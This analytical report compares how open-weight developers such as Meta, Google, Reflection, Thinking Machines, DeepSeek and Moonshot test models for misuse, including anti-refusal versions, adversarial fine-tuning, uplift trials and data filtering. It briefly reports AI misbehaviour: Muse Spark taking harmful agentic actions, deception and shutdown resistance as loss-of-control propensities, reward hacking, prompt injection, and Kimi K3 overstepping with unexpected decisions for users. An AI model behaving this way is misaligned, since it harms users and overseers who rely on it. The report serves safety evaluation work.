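Thinking Machines proposes to widen access to future models step by step. A release might start with hosted access for a small group, expand to monitored public access and end with downloadable weights. Hosted fine-tuning would come between ordinary access and open weights. Along the way, security teams could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had the same model, and vetted researchers could study its internals. The company says the sequence need not end in open weights and each step should depend on the evidence.

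Thinking Machines points out that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that every expansion of access under its plan also lets in more people who might misuse them. Expanding access slowly also has a drawback, because defensive lessons go out of date as models improve.

The company published this plan on 31 July, after it released both Inkling models. Inkling did not go through public stages, because its weights were available on launch day. Inkling-Small came closer to a staged release. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company previewed it on 15 July and said the weights would follow after testing. The weights came out 15 days later.

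Inkling 2 Small is the first model that Thinking Machines has released under the published plan. The company offered it through Tinker with closed weights in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), dated 5 November. It intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) were complete. Testing before publishing the weights is the right order, because the company can still change its mind while it hosts the only copy. But a week leaves little time to act on a bad result, and announcing a date before the tests are finished creates pressure to meet it.

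Thinking Machines also has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop, though it plans to publish a framework with stop conditions. OpenAI defined its High threshold in words but did not publish the numbers. Until Thinking Machines does something similar, outsiders can see that a model went through the stages but not what results it needed to advance.

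The company is also interested in removing dangerous abilities without reducing general intelligence, for instance by filtering the training data. It treats this as an open question because a model that reasons well might work out what the filter removed. In the Inkling cards, the company says only that data curation may include filtering for safety, which is not enough to assume that Inkling lacks hazardous knowledge. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines offers researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits to work on the safety of open-weight models, including ways to favour defensive over offensive skills.

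### Reflection's Beam

Reflection built Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, for coding, reasoning and long tasks that use tools. Weakness at long tasks was the main limit on gpt-oss's cybersecurity ability, so a model designed for such tasks needs careful cyber testing even if nobody trains it to hack.

Further training by an attacker might improve Beam more than it would improve gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected further training to bring little general improvement to gpt-oss, because OpenAI had already trained it so heavily. Reflection reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it trained Beam with reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia processors, and that Beam's abilities were still rising with more computing power, "with no sign of a plateau".

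Continuing at the same scale would cost an attacker more than the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed. If all the processors ran throughout, four weeks would take about 7 million processor-hours, or $14 million at the $2 an hour used earlier for gpt-oss, and Beam's newer processors cost more than that. But an attacker interested in a single field could run a much smaller programme, so the cost of Reflection's run doesn't measure how safe Beam is.

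The safety chapter of Reflection's report is about 40 pages long and has separate sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. Chemistry is more prominent here than in the gpt-oss study, where OpenAI put biology and chemistry in one category and aimed its specialist training mainly at biology.

The chapter has no separate section on adversarial fine-tuning or on an anti-refusal version. Reflection could still have used an altered copy in its weapons or cyber tests, but Beam is a less clear example of worst-case testing than gpt-oss or Inkling.

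Reflection reports that Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged across types of harm and turns of conversation. It says this is the highest rate on harmful requests among open models on the Pareto frontier, meaning models that no other model beats on both measures. A model off that frontier could still refuse more harmful requests, but it would also refuse more harmless ones.

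Reflection also had outside companies test Beam before release. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested its resistance to adversarial attacks and to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack a model that reads it. Gray Swan also tested for reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Irregular, another security company, ran an independent cyber evaluation, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* covers in less than a page.

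Most of Gray Swan's work addresses a different threat from the one that open weights create. In a prompt injection, the victim is the person running the model. An attacker who has downloaded Beam runs it himself and can retrain it if it refuses, so resistance to clever prompts gives little protection against him. Irregular's evaluation is more relevant to that threat.

### What a small trial with novices could show

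Refusal rates and automated tests measure uplift only indirectly. A developer can measure it more directly by having novices attempt a harmless stand-in task with its model, but a small trial is easy to misread. In an invented example, ten novices use a new open model, ten use an existing one, and a grader scores each person out of 100. Everyone using the new model scores 1, as do nine of the people using the existing model. The tenth scores 61, which raises that group's average to 7.

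The whole gap between the models comes from one person. He may have got unusually good help from the existing model, or he may have known more at the start than the others. If prior knowledge explains his 61 and the developer assigned people to models at random, he could just as easily have been in the other group, which would have made the new model look more dangerous.

The difference would not be statistically significant. With one score of 61 and nine scores of 1, the standard error of the average (how far it might be off by chance) is 6 points. The gap between the groups is also 6 points, and researchers usually look for a gap of about two standard errors.

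Such a result would not show that the two models are equally safe, because a trial with ten people in each group could easily miss a difference that mattered. At that size, a conventional test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average user of one model outscores at least about nine in ten users of the other.

Averages are also a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, where a single success may be enough. Nobody in the example did well with the new model, but if one novice in ten could, a group of ten would still include no such person about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Even if one in five could, the group would include none about 11% of the time.

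A trial of this size can support only fairly modest conclusions. The invented result would suggest that most novices got very little help from either model, and would give no sign that the new one helped more. That would be some evidence of low marginal risk, but much weaker evidence about absolute risk. Comparing two models also cannot show how much either one improves on a search engine. Measuring that would require another group working without an AI model, and many more people in each group.

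### How the tests compare with OpenAI's

The table sets the published evidence for the three releases against the five kinds of check.

| Check | gpt-oss | Inkling and Inkling-Small | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates | Scores published | Scores published | Scores published |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement, with scores | CBRN and cybersecurity; company reports results in line with other open models | Biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control |
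| Anti-refusal version | Yes, with scores | Yes, without scores | No separate section in the report |
| Adversarial fine-tuning for new skills | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity, with scores | None described | No separate section in the report |
| Outside review | Three reviewers of the method; SecureBio also tested the altered model | Four testers with early access | Gray Swan, Irregular and other red-teamers |

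Of the three developers, only OpenAI has so far published results from training a model in hazardous skills. Thinking Machines adopted the part of OpenAI's method that takes fewer resources, which is removing the model's refusals.

The newer developers went further in other ways. Thinking Machines considered ease of use as well as ability, which would have improved the gpt-oss study, since that study acknowledged that its scores revealed little about practical obstacles. Thinking Machines also began to hold back weights while outsiders tested the hosted model. Reflection gave chemical weapons their own section in its report. Outside review changed too. OpenAI asked METR and others to criticise its plans, while Thinking Machines and Reflection had outsiders attack the model. A developer would do well to hire both kinds of reviewer, because a critic of the method can catch a badly designed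 test before anyone relies on it, and a hands-on tester can find an ability that the developer missed.

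## Meta and Google: assessing the model as built

According to the documents that accompany their latest open-weight models, Meta and Google mostly test the model they intend to publish and otherwise rely on what they know about stronger models. Neither company describes training the model to be dangerous, the way OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### Why a weak model may not need a simulated attack

A simulated attack takes specialist data, engineers and computing time. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five sizes of model, the smallest of which takes up less than a gigabyte when compressed for phones. Attacking every size in every hazardous field would be a lot of work, and for the smallest models the results would probably be as expected.

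A little notation makes the argument clearer. Call the model's score on a dangerous-capability evaluation s, the most that an attacker could add to it by retraining g, and the developer's capability threshold T. A simulated attack cannot change the decision to release if

s + g < T

because even a successful attack would leave the model below the threshold. The gpt-oss study suggests that g can be small in hacking, and that in biology a developer can find most of it by removing refusals and adding a browser, without any specialist training.

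An attacker who can retrain a model will probably start from the strongest open-weight model available, so releasing a weaker one adds little risk.

Google gave another reason in its 2025 report on Gemma 3, saying it would follow the heuristic that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. A company can then concentrate its testers on one flagship model and test smaller ones more deeply only when they look unusually risky.

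All of this is reasonable for a model far below the threshold, but the developer has to know how far below it is. That requires a score in the relevant field that isn't lowered by refusals, and a threshold precise enough to compare it with. The quantity g is the hardest to know, because the obvious way to find it is to attack a model. Attacking gpt-oss produced small gains in hacking, but that result may not hold for a less heavily trained model.

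### Llama: from human trials to a short statement

Meta once tested uplift on people. Its 2024 report on Llama 3, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, describes two such studies.

In the cyber study, 62 internal volunteers, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices, attempted hacking challenges. Each volunteer first tackled a challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3. Meta compared how many phases of the attack people completed and found no significant uplift for either group. Since everyone used the model second, practice could have made it look more helpful than it was, which makes the negative result a little more convincing. But a slightly harder second challenge could have hidden a real benefit.

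The other study covered chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for an attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training and others had moderate training. Control teams used only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 with web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. Meta found no significant uplift for chemical and biological scenarios, together or separately, and judged that releasing the models carried low risk in this area.

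These trials come closer to measuring uplift than a quiz does, and the tools gave the model a fair chance to help. Meta used a power analysis to choose its sample size for the weapons study, though it did not publish the number of teams. Neither trial included an attacker who retrains the model, and a written plan is not evidence that its author could carry it out.

Meta published much less about Llama 4 in 2025. According to the model card, Meta used expert-designed tests to assess whether the models could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack, but the card gives no scores. For cybersecurity, Meta identified the abilities a catastrophic attack would require, built challenges to test for them, and concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable such an attack. Readers had little published evidence with which to check these claims. A year later, Meta published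 some hazardous-biology scores for one Llama 4 model, Maverick, as a comparison in its report on a different model.

### Muse Spark: high risk before safeguards

That model was Muse Spark, a closed model that powers the Meta AI assistant. When Meta published its results in April 2026, it also replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control.

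Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* explains that, under the policy, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could lead to them. In one scenario, a small group with low or moderate skill gains enough scientific ability to succeed at complex chemical or biological work. A model is "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to any of these scenarios. Meta can deploy a high-risk model only with safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

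Spark reached the high-risk level in chemistry and biology. It scored well above human experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting, but Meta considered those results hard to interpret because ordinary research requires the same skills. So Meta worked with the British AI company Faculty on 44 tasks where real attackers would probably get stuck. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. An answer counted as "possibly enabling" if it got at least half the points and "likely enabling" if it got at least 70%.

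Spark reached one of these levels on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks in planning and operations. Meta used an anti-refusal version for these tests. That version retained some safety training, so the team also used prompts to get past its remaining refusals. The model had no tools, and Meta describes the results as a lower bound on what the model could do with internet access or uploaded documents.

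The strongest open-weight model in the comparison, which Meta does not name, did about as well. It reached one of the two levels on 8 chemical, 9 biological and 12 operational tasks. So by Meta's measure, people could already download a model with much the same dangerous abilities as one that Meta considered high risk without safeguards.

Meta reduced the risk to moderate or lower with refusals, systems to deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of users. Several of these protections exist only while Meta hosts the model, so anyone with the weights would have Spark without them. In Meta's tests of online fraud, Spark by itself complied with requests to play the scammer in a conversation 68.8% of the time, while the full Meta AI system complied at most 0.4% of the time.

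Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment because it assumed "a threat model of a user without access to model weights". This assumption is sensible for a closed model and becomes a problem only if Meta uses the results to justify releasing open weights.

Spark was weaker in cybersecurity. On Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, it solved an average of 65.4% in a single attempt, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%. Irregular also gave it ten simulated attacks that required moving through several connected machines, and it completed none. Meta rated Spark's cyber risk moderate or lower. The company had also trained Spark to refuse cyber misuse and set up monitoring, but it says it based the rating "solely on the capabilities".

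### Muse Glimmer and the inference from a stronger model

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, on 10 August 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta built it by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark. A compressed version runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a well-equipped gaming computer might have.

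Meta says in the model card on Hugging Face that Glimmer does not count as "Frontier AI" under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, because it is generally less capable than Spark. The framework, Meta's main policy on catastrophic risk, therefore did not formally apply to the new open model. Meta assessed Glimmer anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas. It tested for chemical and biological risk directly, but inferred the ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control from Spark, a broadly stronger model that had received the same ones.

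This kind of inference is sound if the stronger model got its rating because it lacked the ability to cause harm, but not if the rating depended on safeguards that the weaker model will not have. Without those safeguards, the weaker model may still be dangerous.

Meta avoided this mistake. Spark was rated moderate in chemistry and biology only because of its safeguards, and that is where Meta ran new tests on Glimmer. In cybersecurity, Spark's rating was based only on its abilities, so Meta could apply it to Glimmer without assuming any filters or monitoring.

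One remaining weakness of the cyber inference is that a model can be weaker overall without being weaker at everything. On a molecular biology test that Meta ran, for example, Google's open Gemma 4 31B scored 50.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's much larger closed model, scored 48.0%. The difference could be chance, but the scores show no sign of the gap that the models' general abilities would suggest. Glimmer is probably worse than Spark at hacking, but the card contains no capture-the-flag results, and a few would have settled the question.

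The more serious weakness is that Spark's cyber rating came from an assessment that excluded fine-tuning because users did not have the weights. Meta has shown that Glimmer as built is probably no more dangerous than Spark as built. But Glimmer's users have the weights, so an attacker can retrain the model, and the Spark tests did not measure how much he would gain by doing so.

Results from Meta's next model suggest that the margin was not very large. Meta published the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) on 9 July, ten weeks after the first report. The updated model's score rose from 65.4% to 92.9% on Cybench and from 43.5% to 59.0% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce flaws in real open-source software. Meta could no longer rule out high cybersecurity risk before safeguards, even though version 1.1 succeeded in only 0.5% of its attempts at Irregular's multi-machine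 attacks.

An attacker could not easily repeat what Meta did, because the company had its own data, staff and computers and started from a stronger model than Glimmer. But part of Spark's weakness looked like the kind that training can fix, since it lay in working habits more than in knowledge. When Meta studied the original Spark's failures on CyberGym, it found that the model usually understood the flaw but tended to guess at inputs from reading the code, while Claude Opus 4.6 built and ran the program to see why its attempts had failed.

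Retraining Glimmer is also cheap. Hugging Face's launch-day guide, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), lists the hardware needed for ordinary fine-tuning. A method that trains only a small set of added weights fits on one Nvidia H100 processor, and supervised training of the whole model needs eight. At the hourly rate of $2 per processor used earlier for gpt-oss, eight would cost $16 an hour. Reinforcement learning on the whole model usually needs more than eight, but the total cost would still be well below the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed.

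The models that seem least in need of a simulated attack are also the cheapest to attack, which weakens the argument that simulating an attack costs too much. Specialist data is the main expense, but a developer that has gathered it for one model can reuse it for the next.

The loss-of-control inference has a different problem, because lower ability does not imply better behaviour. Meta rated Spark partly on its capabilities and partly on its propensities, meaning how likely it was to deceive people or resist being shut down. In one test of harmful actions by AI agents, Spark 1.0 misbehaved 47.7% of the time and the more capable version 1.1 only 1.1%. Whoever holds the weights can also change a model's propensities by retraining it. Meta can reasonably infer only that Glimmer lacks some of the abilities that a loss of control would require.

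### What the Glimmer tests found in chemistry and biology

Meta ran Glimmer on six public or semi-public tests and compared it with two open models of similar size and with Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3. The table shows those results alongside the ones Meta had already published for Spark and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick (open) | Muse Glimmer (open) | Gemma 4 31B (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Muse Spark 1.0 (closed) |
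|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 41.2% | 41.5% | 50.6% | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| Work with human pathogens | 44.9% | 52.3% | 54.0% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 26.1% | 37.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% | 49.7% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 85.9% | 86.5% | 85.9% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 77.1% | 75.2% | 80.5% | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 64.7% | 80.2% | 75.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% |

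The protocol test is ProtocolQA, which OpenAI also used in its gpt-oss study. Meta used a multiple-choice version and counted only the questions a model answered, so its scores are not comparable with OpenAI's.

Small differences in the table mean little. The pathogen test has only 100 questions, so each score has a margin of error of up to about ten points. Meta also got slightly different results when it tested the same model twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, scored 46.9% on the virology test in April and 44.6% in July.

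Meta concludes that Glimmer is unlikely to make new threats possible because it is roughly in line with other models of its size and strictly less capable than larger open-weight models. This argument about marginal risk holds when Glimmer is compared with Kimi K3, which beat it on all six tests. But Glimmer, a model for home computers, scored higher on five of the six than Maverick, a much larger open-weight model with about 400 billion parameters that Meta published in 2025.

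The absolute scores are less reassuring than the comparison. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities on the virology test, according to its creators, while Glimmer scored 37%. This score alone does not show that Glimmer is dangerous, but it rules out the argument that the model is safe because it knows less than the experts.

Meta's rating for absolute risk relies more on its tests of the points where attackers get stuck. It ran these on Glimmer too and again rated the risk moderate or lower. Meta had published Spark's scores on these tests, but the card doesn't include Glimmer's, so readers can't tell whether Glimmer was far below Spark's level or just under it.

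Meta refers readers to the Spark report for its methods, and in that report it used an anti-refusal version where refusals would have distorted the results. The Glimmer card does not specify whether Meta made such a version of Glimmer. Meta removes refused questions before calculating scores, which reduces the effect of refusals, but the questions a model refuses are probably the more hazardous ones.

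Meta also does not state in the card whether Glimmer could use a browser during the chemical and biological tests. Spark had no tools in the most hazardous tests. Meta designed Glimmer to use tools, and it scored 74.6% on DeepSearch QA, a test of web research. If Glimmer had no tools in the hazardous tests, Meta tested a less capable system than ordinary users would have on the day of release.

For everyday misuse, Meta tested Glimmer with filters screening its inputs and outputs. The results should help businesses that add such filters, as Meta recommends, but not people trying to judge what an attacker could do.

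None of this reasoning would apply if Meta released Spark's weights. Meta could not infer a moderate rating for chemistry and biology from a stronger model, or rely on monitoring. The company has promised additional reports if it deploys Spark in a substantially different context. Publishing the weights would count as one, and Meta would then have to stop excluding malicious fine-tuning from its assessment.

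### Gemma: fewer published results for a stronger model

Google published its most detailed dangerous-capability results for an open model in 2024, with Gemma 2. The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, solved 34 of 76 challenges in a public capture-the-flag set and 1 of 13 in Google's own harder set. It solved none of 13 challenges from Hack The Box, a training site for security professionals. Google also tested whether the model could find flaws in code, persuade people and acquire resources on its own. Google used multiple-choice questions to check the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and described that knowledge as low, without giving scores.

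Google deliberately narrowed its testing for Gemma 3 in 2025, when it introduced the heuristic about more capable models. It measured how often Gemma 3 broke its content policies and repeated the CBRN questions because the model had become better at science. It again called the model's CBRN knowledge low and published no scores. In the same report, Google acknowledged that releasing weights is irreversible and therefore calls for rigorous assessment.

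Google DeepMind gives no CBRN or cyber scores in its Gemma 4 technical report. It writes that the models undergo "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models" and that they produced minimal policy violations at every size. The policies cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as instructions for harmful activities, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. Google mentions results for text and images but not for audio, which three of the five sizes accept.

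Google ran these tests without safety filters, which is appropriate for an open release, but the models still had their refusal training. Google says the tests evaluate the models' "inherent capabilities and behaviors". Because the models could still refuse requests, a low rate of violations is mostly evidence about their behaviour rather than their capabilities.

The "low" result for Gemma 3 is not a good guide to Gemma 4. The largest Gemma 3 scored 42.4% on the GPQA science questions, and the largest Gemma 4 scores 84.3%. Scores rose from 29.1% to 80.0% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 4% to 36% on a hard test of tasks in a computer terminal. If better science results were a reason to check Gemma 3 for CBRN knowledge, they are a much stronger reason to check Gemma 4.

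The table above includes some of the missing scores because Meta tested Gemma 4 31B as a rival to Glimmer. Gemma beat Glimmer on four of the six tests. It was within about six points of Muse Spark on every test except the one on protocols, where it was more than eleven points behind. Meta rated Spark high risk partly on the basis of separate tests that it has not reported for Gemma, so these scores are not enough to show that Gemma 4 would be high risk under Meta's policy. But they are close enough to Spark's that Google cannot assume the model is far below that level.

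Google first published its safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024 and has revised it since. The framework defines critical capability levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without protective measures. Google's main protections are safeguards on how people use a model and security against theft of its weights. Publishing the weights removes most of the safeguards and all of the security. If a Gemma model reached a critical level, Google would have few options other than to withhold it.

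Outsiders therefore most need to know how far Gemma 4 is from those levels. In the technical report, Google writes only that it balances development speed with "targeted safety testing" while keeping the framework's commitments. It does not identify the levels it tested for or how close the model came to them. Google also states that Gemma undergoes the same evaluations as Gemini, which may mean that Google ran the full set of dangerous-capability evaluations and did not publish the results. If so, it could answer most of these questions without running new tests.

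Alternatively, Google may have relied on its heuristic and treated a Gemini model's results as covering Gemma 4. As with Meta's inference from Spark, this would work if the Gemini model had stayed below every critical level on ability alone, but not if Google had cleared it because of its filters and monitoring. The technical report does not name a Gemini model whose results would apply.

Google also promises to share models only when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks, and to monitor how people use Gemma after release, though it won't be able to see how they use private copies.

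### Which checks the companies document

The table compares the documents for the latest open models with Meta's report on Muse Spark. "None described" means the document does not describe such a test, though the company may still have run one.

| Check | Muse Spark (closed) | Muse Glimmer (open) | Gemma 4 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates | Scores published | Tested, no refusal scores in the card | Tested, "minimal" violations, no scores |
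| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, with scores | Chemistry and biology, mostly with scores; other ratings inferred | No CBRN or cyber scores |
| Anti-refusal version | Yes, where refusals affected results | None described | None described |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Excluded, because users lack the weights | None described | None described |
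| Outside review | Irregular, Apollo Research and other testers; biosecurity consultants | None described | None described |

Meta clearly has the expertise to test open models more thoroughly. It made an anti-refusal version of Spark, developed its own tests of hazardous chemistry and biology, and brought in outside specialists. But it documents most of this work for Spark, whose weights it has not released, so safeguards can compensate for a mistake. Meta cannot take back Glimmer's weights, yet its main account of testing that model is a few paragraphs in a model card, though it refers readers to a separate report for more detail on its evaluations.

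Both companies defend lighter testing on the principle that effort should match capability. Their open models have become much more capable since 2024, so that principle should have led to more testing. Yet Meta's model card for Glimmer reports no human trials like those for Llama 3, and Google's report on Gemma 4 has no hacking scores like those for Gemma 2.

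## What DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi publish about misuse

The largest open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, are close to the best closed models. It would therefore be harder for these companies to argue, as Meta and Google can, that small open models need only light testing. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimates that its flagship trails the leading closed models by about three to six months in reasoning. In the launch post *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot ranks K3, its largest model, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of the other models it tested.

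DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team explain at length how they build their models. They publish much less about misuse, and most of it concerns how often a model refuses harmful requests. The clearest exception came in October 2026, when Moonshot reported how far it had reduced a new model's hacking ability by filtering the training data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

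The table compares that announcement with five earlier releases. The entries for DeepSeek's R1 come from the version of the paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, those for Qwen2 from the 2024 technical report, and those for Kimi K2 from the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). The K3 entries cover the launch post and Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Refusals and content safety | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Anti-refusal version or adversarial fine-tuning | Outside review before release |
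|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Six public benchmarks and an in-house test, with scores | None described | None described | None described |
| DeepSeek-V4 | No section in the contents list | No section in the contents list | No section in the contents list | No section in the contents list |
| Qwen2 | Four topics in several languages, with scores | None described | None described | None described |
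| Kimi K2 | Automated red-teaming, with scores | None described | None described | None described |
| Kimi K3 | None in the post or card | Some cybersecurity tasks within a coding benchmark, with no separate score | None in the post or card | None in the post or card |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | None reported | One internal hacking test, with scores | None reported, but Moonshot tested a version without the data filtering | None reported |

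### What the refusal tests cover

DeepSeek's most detailed account of safety is about R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. The first R1 paper contained little about safety, but one of its results shows how refusals can distort a test. R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. DeepSeek said the model would have scored over 70% without its safety training, which had taught it to decline some of the questions. Refusals could also make a model appear to have much less hazardous knowledge than it does.

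DeepSeek added safety tests to the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. It ran R1 on six public benchmarks, including a collection of harmful requests called HarmBench, and on 1,120 questions of its own. It also tested the model in 50 languages and against jailbreaks. DeepSeek concluded that R1 by itself had a moderate level of safety, comparable to GPT-4o's, and did considerably better with the company's risk control system on. That system checks conversations against a keyword list and sends suspicious ones to a second model for review.

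DeepSeek published results with and without this system. That makes its report more useful for judging an open release than Meta's everyday-misuse tests of Muse Glimmer, which included filters.

DeepSeek also warned in the *Nature* paper that jailbreaks could make R1 produce dangerous material, that better reasoning could make a harmful plan more workable, and that further fine-tuning could undo a public model's protections, which is the threat that led OpenAI to attack gpt-oss. But the tests DeepSeek described went no further than jailbreaks, so they don't measure how much more dangerous fine-tuning could make R1.

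Refusal scores can also fail to reflect a large change in ability between versions. NIST, the US standards institute, found that DeepSeek's original R1 solved 16.7% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, while the May 2025 update solved 35.5%.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* covers more of the hazards that concern governments. Moonshot used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates hostile prompts, to compare K2 with two DeepSeek models and Qwen3. The prompts covered chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime and other subjects, and ranged from plain requests to conversations that escalated. Moonshot published a pass rate for each kind of attack. A model passes by giving a safe answer, so even these rates don't measure how much it could help someone cause harm if it complied.

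The Qwen team used a similar method for Qwen2. It collected prompts that tend to get past safeguards, covering illegal acts, fraud, pornography and privacy, and counted the harmful answers. The largest Qwen2 model gave harmful answers to about 2% of the fraud prompts and 23% of the pornography prompts, both slightly lower than GPT-4's rates. Results on these four topics don't show whether Qwen2 could help someone make a weapon.

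The Qwen3 report of May 2025 has chapters on architecture, pre-training and post-training but none on safety. Later that year the Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a family of open models that classify prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. Like Llama Guard, it is a separate filter that an attacker can leave out. These documents are too old to be much evidence about the Qwen models that Alibaba is releasing now.

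### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

*DeepSeek-V4* has more than 40 pages of main text. Its contents list includes sections on Chinese writing, search, office work and coding agents, but none on safety, misuse or red-teaming, so any safety results would have to be in a section on another subject. DeepSeek may still publish a fuller account, since it describes the two V4 models as a preview version.

DeepSeek has the skills to run a worst-case test. To build V4, it used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Adversarial fine-tuning requires the same kind of work in a hazardous field, along with suitable data and people who can judge the results. Training V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, would cost far more than training gpt-oss, but DeepSeek could start with the smaller V4-Flash, which has 284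 billion parameters and would cost less to train than V4-Pro.

The K3 model card lists results on 45 benchmarks, from graduate-level science to banking and legal research, and none of them tests for misuse. The closest is Kimi Code Bench 2.0, an in-house set of 80 coding tasks. In a footnote, Moonshot explains that it reports rival models' refusals because the set includes cybersecurity and safety-related tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten tasks and GPT-5.5 refused three. Claude Fable 5 refused one and handed 13 to a fallback. The footnote has no refusal count for K3.

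These refusals could change the ranking. K3 scored 72.9 on the benchmark and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8. If the score is the percentage of tasks solved, and Sol scored zero on the ten it refused, it solved about 74% of the 70 it attempted (64.8 × 80/70). K3's lead would then come entirely from the tasks Sol refused. The refusals matter to a customer choosing a coding assistant, but someone interested in misuse would want K3's score on the cybersecurity tasks alone, which Moonshot presumably has.

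In the launch post, Moonshot lists "excessive proactiveness" as one of K3's limitations. The model may make unexpected decisions for a user when instructions are unclear, so Moonshot advises developers to write stricter limits into their instructions. This warning helps with accidents but not with misuse, since an attacker writes the instructions himself.

Moonshot offered K3 through its own services on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government institutes for testing AI were assessing its hacking ability, as described in UK AISI / CAISI (2026). The interval worked somewhat like the staged release that Thinking Machines proposes, although Moonshot did not present it as one. Its launch post mentions only technical preparations with the companies and volunteers who would help others run the model.

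Moonshot later released K3's weights with a 47-page technical report. Study notes in *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, list a "cyber-capability evaluation" among the results they summarise, but don't identify the evaluator. Moonshot may therefore have published more about K3's hacking ability than its post and model card suggest.

Some of the public evidence about K3 in biology comes from American competitors. Meta included K3 in the six tests it ran on Muse Glimmer, and K3 beat Glimmer on all of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small human trial in which Reflection compared Beam with K3. Twenty people without specialist training tried to plan on paper how to reconstruct a virus, ten with each model. The K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one K3 user scored 56 and the other nine averaged about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically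 significant.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking data

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026, it disclosed that it had found hacking material in two stages of training and removed it, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The stages were mid-training, which comes between the main training run and the final tuning, and reinforcement learning, where some practice tasks involved searching for security flaws. Moonshot kept the general coding tasks.

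Moonshot then tested K3.1 Pro against a similar version trained without these measures. Both models had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the unfiltered version scored 90.5%. Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November.

This comparison is valuable because it measures ability. Few developers have published such a before-and-after score for a model this size. OpenAI tried to learn whether filtering had weakened gpt-oss in biology by comparing it with o4-mini, a different model.

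The effect looks modest, though. K3.1 Pro kept about nine-tenths of the unfiltered version's score and still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of hacking ability in its open models without stopping it. The unfiltered version's score of 90.5% was already close to the test's maximum, so the gap between the two versions might be larger on harder targets. Moonshot designed the test itself, and The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified the results.

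A bigger uncertainty is how easily an attacker could restore the hacking skills Moonshot removed. K3.1 Pro is good at programming, which many hacking skills build on. Training on hacking exercises barely improved gpt-oss, whose main weakness was long tasks. A model that is good at long tasks and lacks only hacking practice might benefit more from that training.

Moonshot is unusually well placed to test whether its filtering withstands fine-tuning, because it has the unfiltered version for comparison. It could fine-tune K3.1 Pro on a modest amount of hacking data and measure how much of the missing 9.5 points comes back. If a few days of training closed the gap, the filtering would mainly stop attackers who don't retrain models. If most of the gap remained after a serious attempt, Moonshot would have good evidence that the safeguard survives release.

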